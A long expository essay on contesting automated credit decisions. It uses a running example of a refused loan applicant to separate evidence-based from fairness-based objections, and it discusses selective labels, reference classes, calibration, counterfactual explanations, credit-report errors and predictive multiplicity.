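# Epistemic and ethical grounds for contesting algorithmic decisions, and why they can come apart

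## What does it mean to contest an algorithmic decision?

Banks, employers, schools and public agencies use machine-learning models, programs that find patterns in past cases, to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a benefit. To contest such a decision is to demand that the organisation that made it reconsider, with the aim of changing the result. Researchers call a system contestable when the people it affects can do this. Much of their interest dates from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which mentions a right to contest certain fully automated decisions.

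People object to algorithmic decisions for two different reasons. A refused applicant may think that the organisation has misjudged her. Or she may think that it has treated her unfairly, or broken rules it claims to follow, even if its prediction about her was sound. People often make both complaints together and in similar terms, but the two need different proof, and one can succeed where the other fails. Credit scoring is a convenient example for distinguishing them because a lending decision depends on very few numbers.

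### How a lender gets from an application to an answer

A lender wants to know whether an applicant will repay a loan, which nobody can observe on the day she applies. The lender does have features, meaning recorded facts about her such as salary, age or past defaults. A model built from the records of earlier borrowers converts those features into a predicted probability of repayment. The lender approves the application if that probability is above a threshold it has chosen in advance, and otherwise refuses. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe lending in these terms and point out that the prediction is never perfect. A young applicant with a high salary and little debt will very likely repay, but she may still lose her job and default.

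Real credit checks are more complicated. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scores people from 100 to 999 by adding up points on twelve criteria, and banks use that score alongside other data. The European Central Bank's Banking Supervision arm, which oversees large euro-area banks, reported in November 2025 that the AI models in its sample mostly supported human decisions on credit, except that banks sometimes automated decisions on small retail loans. A fully automatic refusal is therefore most realistic for a modest consumer loan.

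The lender sets the threshold. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007), written for US bank examiners, describes each bank as choosing cut-off scores that suit its own risk tolerance.

### Ana's refusal

Take a lender that earns 1 unit when a borrower repays and loses 4 when a borrower defaults. Refusing an application earns nothing and costs nothing. If p is the probability that an applicant will repay, the lender's expected profit from approving her is

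p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

This is zero when p is 0.80, so the lender breaks even at that repayment probability and approves only applicants above it. In general, the break-even probability is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain.

Ana applies for a loan. The model estimates a 0.74 chance that she will repay, and the lender refuses. If it lent to a hundred people with that chance of repaying, it could expect to earn 74 units from those who repaid and lose 104 on the 26 who did not, a net loss of 30 units.

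Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, write a bank's expected return in the same way, and one of their simulations with US credit scores uses the same four-to-one ratio. Another uses ten to one, which would raise the break-even point to about 0.91. In a worked example in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the bank earns the interest if the borrower repays and loses the whole sum if she defaults. On those assumptions, a loan of 4 units at 25% interest gives the numbers for Ana's lender. Both the example and Ana's case leave out budget limits and the cost of reviewing applications.

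A lender can rationally refuse someone who will probably repay if wrongly approving a loan costs it much more than wrongly refusing one. This can justify refusing Ana, even though the lender itself puts the odds that she will repay at almost three to one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank declining a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

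Elkan also warns that a refusal should carry the same value whether or not the applicant would have repaid, because the lender has the same cash either way. Suppose Ana's lender instead booked a loss of 1 for each good customer it turned away, while still booking a gain of 1 for each good customer it accepted. It would be counting the same profit twice, its break-even point would drop from 0.80 to about 0.67, and Ana would get her loan. The figure of 0.80 is correct only as an account of the lender's money, however, and leaves out the harm a wrongful refusal does to Ana.

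### What Ana could ask for

With the refusal in hand, Ana could ask several things of the lender, and most of them are not contestation.

Ana could ask what to change so that the lender approves her next time. The technical literature calls this recourse, and a typical answer is to pay off a credit card and reapply. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish recourse from contestation by what the applicant believes. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the lender judged her correctly and wants to become someone who gets the loan and repays it, while one who contests the decision maintains that the lender is wrong about her as she is now. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, instead distinguish the two by time, with recourse aimed at a future decision and contestation at a past one. They also describe recourse as cooperative and contestation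 as adversarial, since a lender may prefer that Ana never finds its mistake.

Recourse and contestation also require different information. For recourse, Ana needs to know what she can change, such as her debts. If she suspects discrimination, she needs to know whether the lender would have approved her if her ethnicity were different and everything else were the same. That information would be useless as advice, because she can't change her ethnicity, but it could be the evidence she needs to contest the decision.

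She could also ask why she was refused. An explanation may help her to contest the refusal or to plan, but it doesn't change the refusal itself. In October 2026, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four cases about how openly SCHUFA must explain its scoring back to Dresden for a new hearing, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. A claimant could win that argument and still keep the same score. She also doesn't strictly need an explanation to object. Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues note in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) that an applicant can object to a refusal whatever the reason for it. But knowing the reason lets her respond to it. In their example, an applicant learns that career breaks counted against her and replies with evidence that her employer encouraged the breaks for training.

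Finally, Ana could ask whether the lender should use this model at all. Huang and Grote call this a question of justification, and it concerns everyone the model might assess. Experts answer it by examining the model's overall track record and factors such as privacy and performance across demographic groups. Even if the model's use is justified, Ana can still contest her own result. For example, she can accept that the model is right about 95 people in every 100 and argue that she is one of the other five.

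### How much does contestability cover?

Contestability has no settled definition. Huang and Grote deliberately define it narrowly, as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision about her be revoked. They use "revoke" as shorthand for remedies that include reviewing the decision, correcting it and rerunning the procedure. They have in mind a layperson, perhaps with expert help, who faces a single unfavourable, fully automated decision. The information need not be an explanation. A report that the model was very uncertain about Ana would count if it helped her case.

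Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, define contestability much more broadly. Based on a systematic literature review, they treat it as openness to human intervention throughout a system's life, within a continuing procedural relationship between the people it affects and the people who control it. Their framework has five system features, including explanations and a way to request human review, and six development practices, including outside oversight. A lender that followed it would start long before Ana applied, for instance by letting people inside and outside the company challenge its choices of data and model.

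Huang and Grote reply that this definition takes in much of what they call justification. The information that defends a model for a whole population may be quite different from the information Ana needs to challenge one refusal, and people who design safeguards should know which they are trying to supply. This seems right for a case like Ana's. But the narrow definition has a drawback, because some wrongs are visible only in the aggregate. Ana cannot tell from her own file whether the lender turns down women, or people from her part of town, more often than their repayment records warrant, though an auditor might be able to. So even if she is challenging only her own refusal, she may depend on wider arrangements, such as audits, for her evidence.

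The disagreement extends beyond academic papers. In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight ethical principles for AI, including contestability, and invited comments. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analysed the 65 published submissions that mentioned contesting, appeals, redress or related terms. They found no consensus on what contestability is. Some respondents valued it for its own sake, and a couple called it close to a democratic right. Others saw it as part of accountability or fairness, or as a practical tool for securing them. Respondents also differed over what people should be able to challenge. The government's draft mentioned the use or output of an algorithm, and many respondents wanted to add its design, its training data or its effects on whole groups.

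All this mostly concerns what a challenge targets and how to bring one. Leofante and colleagues, for example, distinguish objections to an output, to the reasoning behind it and to the entire model. They require a contestation to come with grounds, but the same target can be challenged on different grounds, since Ana could object to the same output as mistaken or as unfair. Huang and Grote discuss discrimination, errors in the data and a poor fit between the model and the individual as bases for the same kind of demand.

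### Two grounds for the same demand

Complainants seldom say whether their objection is epistemic or ethical. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published by Germany's national federation of consumer organisations (vzbv), analyses complaints about SCHUFA's new credit score that consumer advice centres gathered between March and May 2026. The cases are selected and striking, so they can't be used to estimate how common each complaint is. One consumer with more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts objected to a score of 695. Another asked what a home has to do with a person's finances. A 22-year-old complained that SCHUFA was treating ordinary facts of being young as signs of risk.

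That last complaint could mean that a short credit history does not predict default, or that nobody should hold his age against him even if it does. Good default statistics might settle the first point but would not help with the second.

An *epistemic ground* is the claim that a decision is likely wrong on the evidence. Ana might say, "Your file lists a default that belongs to another woman with my name. Without it, I would be above 0.80." She is arguing that the lender should have approved her under its own policy, without disputing its aims or its threshold. Her evidence has to raise the lender's estimate that she will repay from 0.74 to above 0.80. Insisting that she will probably repay is not enough, because the lender already believes that.

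An *ethical ground* is the claim that a decision is unfair or breaches the decision maker's own stated norms, whether or not the prediction is right. Ana might say: "Even if people like me repay 74 times in 100, part of that figure comes from my postcode, and you should not turn me down because my neighbours defaulted." Checking her file for errors would not answer this objection, and a more accurate model might give her postcode more weight. If she appealed instead to a rule the lender had adopted or announced, she would be using an *own-norms ground*, which is one kind of ethical ground. Freiesleben and colleagues analyse only errors in the decision maker's beliefs, but they accept that a person can object ethically to a decision that follows correctly from the data. Their example is a school whose threshold for detecting cheats carries too high a risk of false accusations. Ana could object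 similarly to the 0.80 threshold, which the lender calculated from its own gains and losses without counting hers.

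## When is a decision wrong on the evidence?

Ana's lender could have misjudged her in several ways. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish these by comparing the decision that fits the facts, the decision that fits the evidence, and the decision the lender made.

### Three decisions to compare

Let y stand for what the lender wants to know: 1 if Ana would repay, 0 if she would not. If 1 also means approval and 0 refusal, a decision is *correct in fact* when it matches y:

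d* = y

The lender can't observe y. It works from Ana's features, x, and a threshold, τ (the Greek letter tau), which is 0.80 in her case. Write p(x) for the true probability that an applicant with features x repays. A decision is *correct on the evidence* when it approves her if that probability is above the threshold and refuses her otherwise:

d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

But the lender doesn't know p(x) either, and it may not even have x right. It has a model's estimate, p̂, and the data in its file, x̃. Its actual decision is

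d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The decision is wrong in fact when d̂(x̃) differs from d*, and wrong on the evidence when d̂(x̃) differs from d(x). Both tests compare decisions, so an error in the probability matters only if it puts Ana on the wrong side of the threshold. If her true probability were 0.79, the model's 0.74 would be five points too low, but the refusal would still be correct on the evidence.

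Freiesleben and colleagues use different terms for these ideas, and the terms can mislead. They call a decision that is correct on the evidence "epistemically correct" and one that is correct in fact "normatively correct", although whether Ana would repay is a matter of fact. They reason that a lender has committed itself to lending to people who will repay, so its own principle requires the decision that matches y. By "ethical" they mean only that a decision maker has committed itself to some maxim, whether or not the maxim is morally justified. So when they write that certain evidence should lead a lender to reverse a refusal by its own ethical norms, they aren't calling the refusal unfair. A complaint that the lender got Ana's chance of repaying wrong is still an epistemic ground.

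### Ana's refusal in three versions

In each version below, the lender refuses Ana because the model puts her at 0.74.

Suppose Ana's file lists another woman's default, her true data give a 0.88 probability of repayment, and the model is sound, so it would also have produced 0.88 from a correct file. The refusal is wrong on the evidence, and Ana can complain that the lender judged her on somebody else's record. She accepts the model, so the lender could contest her complaint only by questioning the model it relies on. Even if Ana would have defaulted, as 12 in every 100 people with her true data would, the lender would have reached the right answer by luck, and the refusal would still have been wrong on the evidence.

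Now suppose Ana's file is accurate but the model underestimates how likely people like her are to repay. Of every hundred applicants with her features, 84 would repay, but the model predicts 74. This refusal is wrong on the evidence too, but it is harder for Ana to contest. The lender can truthfully reply that her data are right and that the model did well in its tests. She has to challenge the estimate itself, which takes information about the model that applicants seldom have.

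Finally, suppose the file and the model are both right. Of every 100 people with Ana's features, 74 would repay, and Ana is one of them. Refusing her a loan is wrong in fact but correct on the evidence. If the lender refuses all 100, 74 of those decisions are wrong in fact, though all of them are correct on the evidence.

Ana was unlucky in this way, so she can't complain that the lender reasoned badly from the evidence it had. She could change the evidence by offering facts the model didn't use, or she could object to the threshold itself on ethical grounds.

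Freiesleben and colleagues nonetheless classify such a refusal as contestable, and they rank an error of fact as a stronger ground for reversal than an error on the evidence. They concede that an applicant may have no evidence of such an error when the lender decides. Their example is someone who would later win the lottery and repay, although all the observable evidence is against repayment. They write that catching this mistake in time would take Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the complete state of the world and can calculate the future from it. Their ranking makes more sense for another of their cases, a student accused of cheating. She either cheated or didn't, and her drafts might show which. Ana's repayment lies in the future, and the refusal itself prevents it.

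### Mistaken refusals leave no record

A lender finds out that it wrongly approved someone when the borrower defaults, but it doesn't find out when it has wrongly refused someone. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from, here "repaid" or "defaulted", and the lender's own decisions determine which labels it sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces the phrase to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. A court that keeps a defendant in jail can't learn what the defendant would have done if released. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general difficulty as testing a new system on data that the old system produced.

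This matters most when the model underestimates people like Ana, because the error can sustain itself. The lender refuses everyone with her features because the model estimates their probability of repayment at 0.74, so it never collects the repayments that would show the true figure to be 0.84. The model's test results don't settle the matter if the lender ran the tests on its own borrowers. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that such tests systematically misstate a lending model's accuracy and fairness for applicants as a whole.

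Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that a common fairness measure always shows two groups as equal if a lender calculates it from approved applicants alone. The measure compares the groups by the share of people who would repay that the lender approves. Everyone in the sample got a loan, so the share is 100% in both groups no matter whom the lender turned away.

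*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes "reject inference", a family of methods popular in credit that fill in the missing outcomes of refused applicants by extrapolating from accepted ones or giving some accepted applicants extra weight. In the setting that Valdrighi and colleagues analyse, the error in a group's estimated repayment rate equals the share of the group refused multiplied by the average error in the guesses about those people. If a lender refuses 40% of a group and guesses the refused applicants' repayment rate ten points too low, its estimate for the whole group will be four points too low. The lender can't measure the ten-point error directly, because the people it refused never had loans.

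A more direct remedy is to lend to a few people the model would refuse. Valdrighi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a decision maker in this position must randomize some of its decisions to avoid making the bias worse. Ana's lender could approve a hundred applicants with her features as a trial. It should expect to lose 30 units if 0.74 is right, or gain 20 if the true figure is 0.84, and it could usually tell which was right from the number of repayments. The trial would correct the model for later applicants, but the lender would learn much less about Ana herself, because even if she took part and repaid, her one repayment would be consistent with either figure.

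It is also unclear whether a refused applicant has a label at all. Valdrighi and colleagues note that their method works whether the label exists but is unobserved, or is created only by the loan and so is undefined for anyone refused. Freiesleben and colleagues give every individual a value of y, so they need the label to exist. If it doesn't, there is no fact about whether Ana would have repaid, and the version of her case in which she is merely unlucky is impossible. She could still complain about a wrong file or a wrong estimate, because both complaints depend on comparing the refusal with a probability, which a lender can at least try to estimate from similar people who did borrow.

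### Does Ana have a probability of her own?

Anyone who complains that the estimate is wrong assumes that there is a true number, here 0.84. Freiesleben and colleagues define that number as the probability of repayment given Ana's features, and they call decisions correct or incorrect on the evidence only relative to a chosen set of features. The figure therefore describes applicants who share Ana's recorded data. If the lender recorded one more fact about each of them, Ana's figure could change, and a refusal that was correct relative to the old features could be incorrect relative to the new ones.

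Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is a group in which one counts how often something happens, and the problem arises because everyone belongs to many such groups. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give a formal version in which a person belongs to two classes, neither of which contains the other, and the outcome is more common in one than in the other. Suppose 84 in 100 past borrowers with Ana's income and debts repaid, but only 70 in 100 past borrowers with a credit history as short as hers did. Both counts are accurate, but they support different decisions.

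Somebody has to choose which differences between Ana and other people to ignore. If the lender counts only people who match her in both respects, there may be very few of them. If it insists on a match in every respect, there are none, because Ana is alone in her class. Roth and Tolbert point out that machine learning doesn't avoid this choice, since training a model amounts to finding the groupings automatically.

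A bad choice of class can also be an insult. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident from the life of the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member of a Washington club. A white woman there took him for an attendant and handed him her coat check. Most of the club's attendants were Black and few of its members were, so her guess was statistically reasonable based on race alone. But the attendants all wore uniforms, so she would have guessed correctly if she had classed him by dress.

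Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability that is meant to guide belief. Some accounts interpret a probability as a propensity (a physical tendency of a thing or situation to produce an outcome), and others as a credence (a person's degree of belief). *The reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) applies Hájek's point to both and argues that moving from one to the other still leaves open which objective facts should govern the belief. If the lender says that 0.74 is merely its degree of belief about Ana, she can still ask why it based that belief on her short credit history and not on her income.

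Ana might have a true probability of her own that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of features. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) model this idea in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, where Nature assigns each person a probability and then draws the outcome. But these probabilities might all be 0 or 1, with every outcome settled in advance, and we can't tell from the recorded outcomes whether they are. If they are, a decision judged against everything there is to know is correct on the evidence exactly when it is correct in fact, and being unlucky is another case of incomplete information. No lender could apply that standard to Ana. Dwork and colleagues also explain why it has become harder to rely on counting similar people instead. Counting works when a model sorts people into a few types, but fails when the model uses records such as online transactions and browsing data, which make each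 borrower unique.

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) surveys nine conceptions of probability. Dawid thinks attempts to derive one person's risk from group frequencies don't entirely succeed, and so starts instead with individual risks and asks what they imply about group frequencies. This approach leads to essentially unique values, but only relative to a stated body of information, and usually nobody can compute them. Dawid still finds the idea of individual risk deeply problematic, but allows that people can use it with care.

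That seems to be enough for a dispute between Ana and her lender. The lender chose the features, so she can hold it to the probability they support without claiming that a more fundamental probability exists. She may still make a separate complaint about the choice of features.

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, goes further and denies that any probability is independent of a method. To predict anything, we first simplify the situation and then turn the simplification into a number. Höltgen thinks this holds even for gambling, where the odds look objective because we assume a fair device and ignore other information. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that used some of that information to predict roulette better than the standard odds.

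For Höltgen, predictions are useful when they are calibrated, meaning that over a given set of cases, the predicted probabilities add up to the number of times the event happens. If the lender gives each of a hundred applicants a 0.74 chance of repaying and 74 of them would repay, it can foresee exactly what lending to them would cost, but not which 74 would repay. On this view, Ana should say that the model's predictions are too low for a group she belongs to and that another method would do better, rather than that the model missed her true probability. She can leave her complaint about the wrong file as it is, because the lender's own method produces 0.88 when given the right data.

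Calibration, however, again raises the question of which group to use. Suppose the lender shows that its scores are calibrated for both women and men, so that in each group 74 in 100 people who score 0.74 repay. Many writers conclude that the score then means the same thing for everyone. Hu (2024) disputes this in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, because each person belongs to many groups. Ana is a woman, but she also has a short credit history, and perhaps 84 in 100 people with that history and her score repay. The lender's figures give no reason to interpret her score by her sex rather than her credit history. The lender can't solve this by calibrating the model for every group, because unless its predictions are perfect, one can always define a group made up of people it got wrong. By the same argument, Ana can't establish that her probability is 0.84 just by naming a group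 in which people with her score do better.

Some computer scientists therefore ask whether data can refute the model, rather than what the true probability is. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) states that although we can't measure one person's probability, we can measure the average in a large class if we have enough data, and a model whose predictions don't match that average is wrong. Dwork and colleagues turn this into a demanding standard, which a model meets if no test in a specified family can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes generated from the model's own probabilities. They also show that it is harder to build a model that withstands auditors who can query it freely, and they take this as an argument for giving auditors that access rather than only a record of past predictions.

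Roth and Tolbert use the same principle to argue that the problem shrinks when models make many predictions. If two models disagree substantially about a large number of people, those people form a reference class. The average outcome in that class can't match both models' predictions, so it will reveal an error in at least one model, which its makers can correct. Two equally well-supported models can therefore keep disagreeing only about a small share of people, though Roth and Tolbert accept that the problem remains for any single person.

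Selective labels create a further obstacle for Ana. A model that gives her group 0.74 and a rival that gives it 0.84 can't both fit the group's repayment rate. But a lender that has used the 0.74 model from the start has refused the whole group, so it has no repayment rate to check the models against unless it made some trial loans.

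## What evidence shows that a decision was mistaken?

To get her loan, Ana needs evidence that this particular refusal was a mistake, not just that lenders make mistakes. Researchers most often propose to help by explaining the model, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard kinds of explanation can't establish that a particular decision was mistaken, even when they reveal something absurd.

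### What an absurd explanation proves

Their example uses German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 700 were good risks and 300 were bad. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts applicants using a series of questions about their features, with no limit on the number of questions. The resulting tree was 16 questions deep and classified 68.0% of the test applicants correctly, compared with about 70% if everyone had been approved.

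They then generated a counterfactual explanation for every applicant the tree refused. An explanation of this kind names a small change to the application that would have produced the opposite decision. One applicant had asked for 1,344, and the tree would have approved a request for 1,382. It makes no sense that asking for 38 more should turn a bad risk into a good one. (The researchers chose this applicant because the change was the smallest they found, so most explanations will look less silly.)

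Two applications this similar presumably deserve the same decision, and the tree treats them differently, so it must be wrong about one of them. This doesn't show that the refusal was the mistake, because the tree could instead be wrong about the larger loan. The applicant could argue, "If you would lend me 1,382, you should certainly lend me 1,344." That is a good argument against a lender that stands by the larger loan. But the lender can reply that approving the larger loan would have been the mistake, and it gives up nothing by saying so because nobody applied for that loan.

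A toy model in the same paper makes the point exactly. Each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which is also her true probability of repaying, and the threshold is 0.5. The correct decision on the evidence is therefore to approve applicants above 0.5. The model's estimates, however, rise and then fall:

p̂(x) = 2x if x < 0.5, and 2 − 2x otherwise

The model approves applicants with x between 0.25 and 0.75. It gives an applicant at x = 0.20 an estimate of 0.40 and refuses her. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan at x = 0.26, where the model's estimate is 0.52. She is right that the two cases deserve the same decision, but both deserve a refusal, since the true probabilities are 0.20 and 0.26. The model's mistake is therefore approving applicants at 0.26, not refusing her.

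Freiesleben and colleagues prove general results of this kind for three types of explanation. Each time, they assume that the explanation conflicts with a common-sense rule about lending and that the rule is correct. For counterfactual explanations, the rule is that very similar applicants deserve the same decision. If the model breaks that rule, it decides wrongly about the applicant or someone very similar to her.

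Another method, anchors, identifies a condition that almost guarantees the model's decision for similar applicants, such as "every loan longer than 31 months is refused". This can conflict with a rule that certain facts, such as large savings, are reason enough to approve. If similar applicants meet both conditions more often than the anchor fails to predict the model's decision, the decision for at least one of them is again wrong.

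The result for LIME is weaker. This method fits a linear formula to the model's estimates around one applicant to show which features raise or lower the estimate. Suppose LIME shows that a higher income lowers Ana's estimate, although it actually makes repayment more likely. If the formula fits the model closely enough, some estimate near Ana must be wrong, but every decision near her could still be right. In the toy model, the estimates around x = 0.60 fall as the true probability rises, yet the model correctly approves everyone in that area.

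Even in the best cases, breaking a common-sense rule does not prove that a decision was mistaken, because the rule can be wrong. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the 18-year-old can legally sign a contract. A very high income may come from irregular self-employment, which may make it less dependable.

Explanations may still be enough to get Ana's refusal reviewed. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn a decision, and their definition of contestability requires only the first. An absurd counterfactual might meet that lower standard. But Freiesleben and colleagues note that most models make errors somewhere, so a lender that reviewed every refusal with an error nearby might have to review a great many.

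An explanation can also help people see which of their own evidence is relevant. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan whose hospital uses a model to predict chronic fatigue. The model rates him as high risk, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would not have done so if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain little iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder whose sufferers tend to have too much iron, so the pattern behind the prediction doesn't fit him. He learned from the explanation which pattern to challenge, but he needed his diagnosis and some medical knowledge to challenge it. Even then, he may not have shown that the prediction is wrong, because thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue.

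In another of their cases, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The ratio on file is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical slip, a faulty formula or old data. She would discover the error if the bank happened to tell her that a ratio below some figure would have got her the loan, and she knew that hers was already below it. But any refusal has many true counterfactual explanations, and the bank might give her one about her savings instead. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank simply show her the data and ask whether the data are correct.

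### Wrong data

Ana's case is like the version of Aisha's in which her file lists another woman's default. Ana has to show that the default isn't hers, perhaps with a date of birth or an account number, and that the lender would have approved her without it. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this is enough to show the refusal was mistaken, provided the model is right about applicants whose data are correct. The model scores Ana at 0.88 with an accurate file, so her challenge succeeds. If removing the default raised her score only to 0.78, the refusal would stand.

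Errors in credit files are common, but most of them probably change nothing. The best evidence is still a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency. Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* describes how 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from the three national credit bureaus with a study associate, who encouraged them to dispute any error that might affect their credit score. FICO, which produces the most common US credit score, rescored the reports with possible errors. The FTC then compared each volunteer's reports before and after the dispute.

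About 26% of the volunteers found and disputed an error that might have mattered, and according to insideARM, half of those saw their score change. A bureau corrected at least one error for one in five volunteers. But only 5% of the volunteers, or roughly a fifth of those who filed a dispute, had errors that could have led to worse terms for a loan or insurance.

These figures count people who had an error in at least one of their reports. The volunteers checked 2,968 reports, or almost three each (Claims Journal, 2013), so a lender that consults a single bureau will come across errors less often than one time in five. Equifax, one of the three bureaus, objected that other studies had found lower rates. PERC, a research organisation that had published its own study of accuracy in 2011, nonetheless said the two studies had key similarities in methods and results (PERC, 2017).

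The FTC's count could also be too low, since it relied on the bureaus to confirm the errors. In a follow-up study, the FTC found that most people whose disputes had not been settled still believed their report contained something false. Some of them may have been mistaken, but the bureaus may also have failed to confirm real errors.

More recent surveys give higher figures but weaker evidence. In a Consumer Reports (2021) survey, 34% of nearly 6,000 volunteers who checked their own credit reports said they had found an error. Most of the errors were in personal details such as a name or address, and only 11% of participants reported a mistake about an account. In Consumer Reports' *Almost Half of Participants in Credit Checkup Study Find Errors* (2024), 44% of those who managed to open their reports reported errors. Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* adds that more than a quarter reported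 serious errors involving debts. About 1,100 of the 4,300 people in that survey couldn't open their reports, according to Money Talks News' *Credit Report Errors Are More Common Than You Might Think*. The surveys can't show that credit files have got worse since 2012, because nobody checked whether the reported errors were real and people who already suspect a problem have more reason to take part.

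Complaints are an even poorer measure. A National Consumer Law Center brief, NCLC (2026), reports that 5 million people complained to a federal regulator about the three bureaus in 2025, and it names "mixed files" like Ana's as one source of error. But the brief still takes its error rates from the FTC's old study. Kiplinger's *The Hidden Credit Report Crisis That Could Cost You Thousands* reports that credit-repair firms are flooding the bureaus too, so a rise in complaints needn't mean a rise in errors.

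The general statistics give the lender a reason to let Ana see her file, but they provide little evidence about whether the lender was wrong to refuse her. She needs the corrected file and the model's output for it to determine that.

### When equally good models disagree

Suppose Ana's file is accurate, but she suspects the model is at fault. The lender's developers chose some of its settings based on what they know about lending, took others from convention, and left a few to chance, such as the random numbers used to start training. Other choices could have produced a model that was just as accurate overall but approved Ana. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call the collection of equally good models a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

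Most researchers define the set of models by performance alone. Freiesleben and colleagues also require that the models come from the same selection process, so that each one fits both the data and what the developers know about lending. If the lender has no good reason to think its own model is the best in the set, disagreement among the models is evidence about the risk of error.

Let q be the share of such models that would approve Ana. Her true data support one decision or the other. If they support approval, a model drawn at random from the set is wrong about her with probability 1 − q. If they support refusal, it is wrong with probability q. Nobody has to know which of these is the case to conclude that

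probability that a randomly drawn model is wrong about Ana ≥ min(q, 1 − q)

The lender can estimate the right-hand side by training multiple models by the same process and counting their decisions. If 30 of 100 models approve Ana and 70 refuse her, the estimate is 0.30. The largest possible value is 0.50, when the models split evenly.

The theorem concerns a model drawn at random, whereas Ana's refusal came from one particular model that we already know refuses her. The theorem therefore doesn't show that there is a 30% chance her refusal was wrong. The 30 approving models are wrong if refusal is the correct decision, and the other 70, including hers, are wrong if approval is correct. The bound holds in either case, so it doesn't show how likely each case is.

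Ana could get to 30% by also assuming that each of the 100 models is equally likely to be the one that is right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues come close to this assumption when they write that all the models have an equal claim to represent the truth. But the models may share a flaw. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) stress in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* that models can agree with each other and all be wrong. Even if Ana's assumption were true, it would hardly win her the loan, since the odds would still favour the lender by 70 to 30.

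She might do better to ask for the models' estimates rather than their decisions. Suppose the 70 models that refuse her give her an average repayment probability of 0.76, and the 30 that approve her give an average of 0.95. The average over all 100 is then about 0.82, which is above the threshold. If the 30 approving models averaged only 0.83, the overall average would be about 0.78, which is below it. A lender with no reason to prefer any one model seems to have a better case for using the average than for using whichever model it happened to deploy. If so, the same 30–70 split supports reversing the refusal in the first example and upholding it in the second.

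The estimate of 0.30 also depends on how thoroughly the lender searched for rival models, and it tends to be too low when there are too few. If the true split is even and the lender trains only two models, they will agree half the time and the estimate will then be zero, so on average it will be 0.25 instead of 0.50.

Training many models doesn't help much if they are all alike. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, study the same quantity under the name "conflict ratio". They built an artificial dataset in which good models should split evenly on half of the cases. When they trained 10,000 models on the same records, they found far too little disagreement. With just 200 models, each trained on a different random sample of those records, they came close to the right answer. A lender could therefore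 report in good faith that its models agree about Ana when they agree only because they are nearly identical.

The opposite mistake is to count models that aren't as good as the best one. In the main experiments by Frohnapfel and colleagues, a model qualified if its accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's. On their employment data, the best model was right about 78% of the time, so models that were right about 68% of the time also qualified. A lender could fairly object that the weaker models' predictions are less credible.

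Credit data seem to support many models that perform about equally well. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) examines nine public credit datasets with between 1,000 and about 250,000 records, and reports a "Rashomon ratio" for each, which is the share of candidate models that perform about as well as the best one. The ratio ranges from 0.45 to 1. It is 0.80 for German Credit and 1 for four of the nine datasets. But a high ratio means only that the lender had many models to choose from. They might all refuse Ana, so she would still need the count for her own application.

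Disagreement is perhaps most useful as a reason for someone to review a case. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that organisations use human judgement when disagreement about a person is high. Banerjee and colleagues tested a system that sends cases to an expert when a group of models is nearly split or when small changes to the input shift their predictions. Compared with checking a single model in this way, it let far fewer wrong predictions through and sent only moderately more cases to the expert. Lenders can also try to reduce the disagreement. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes using data held back from training to correct the models, but a lender that has never lent to people like Ana has no outcomes for them to hold back.

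### Facts the model never saw

Now suppose Ana's file and the estimate of 0.74 are both right, but she has just signed a permanent contract for a better-paid job that starts next month. The model has no feature for future jobs. Among people with her features who also hold such a contract, 86 in 100 would repay.

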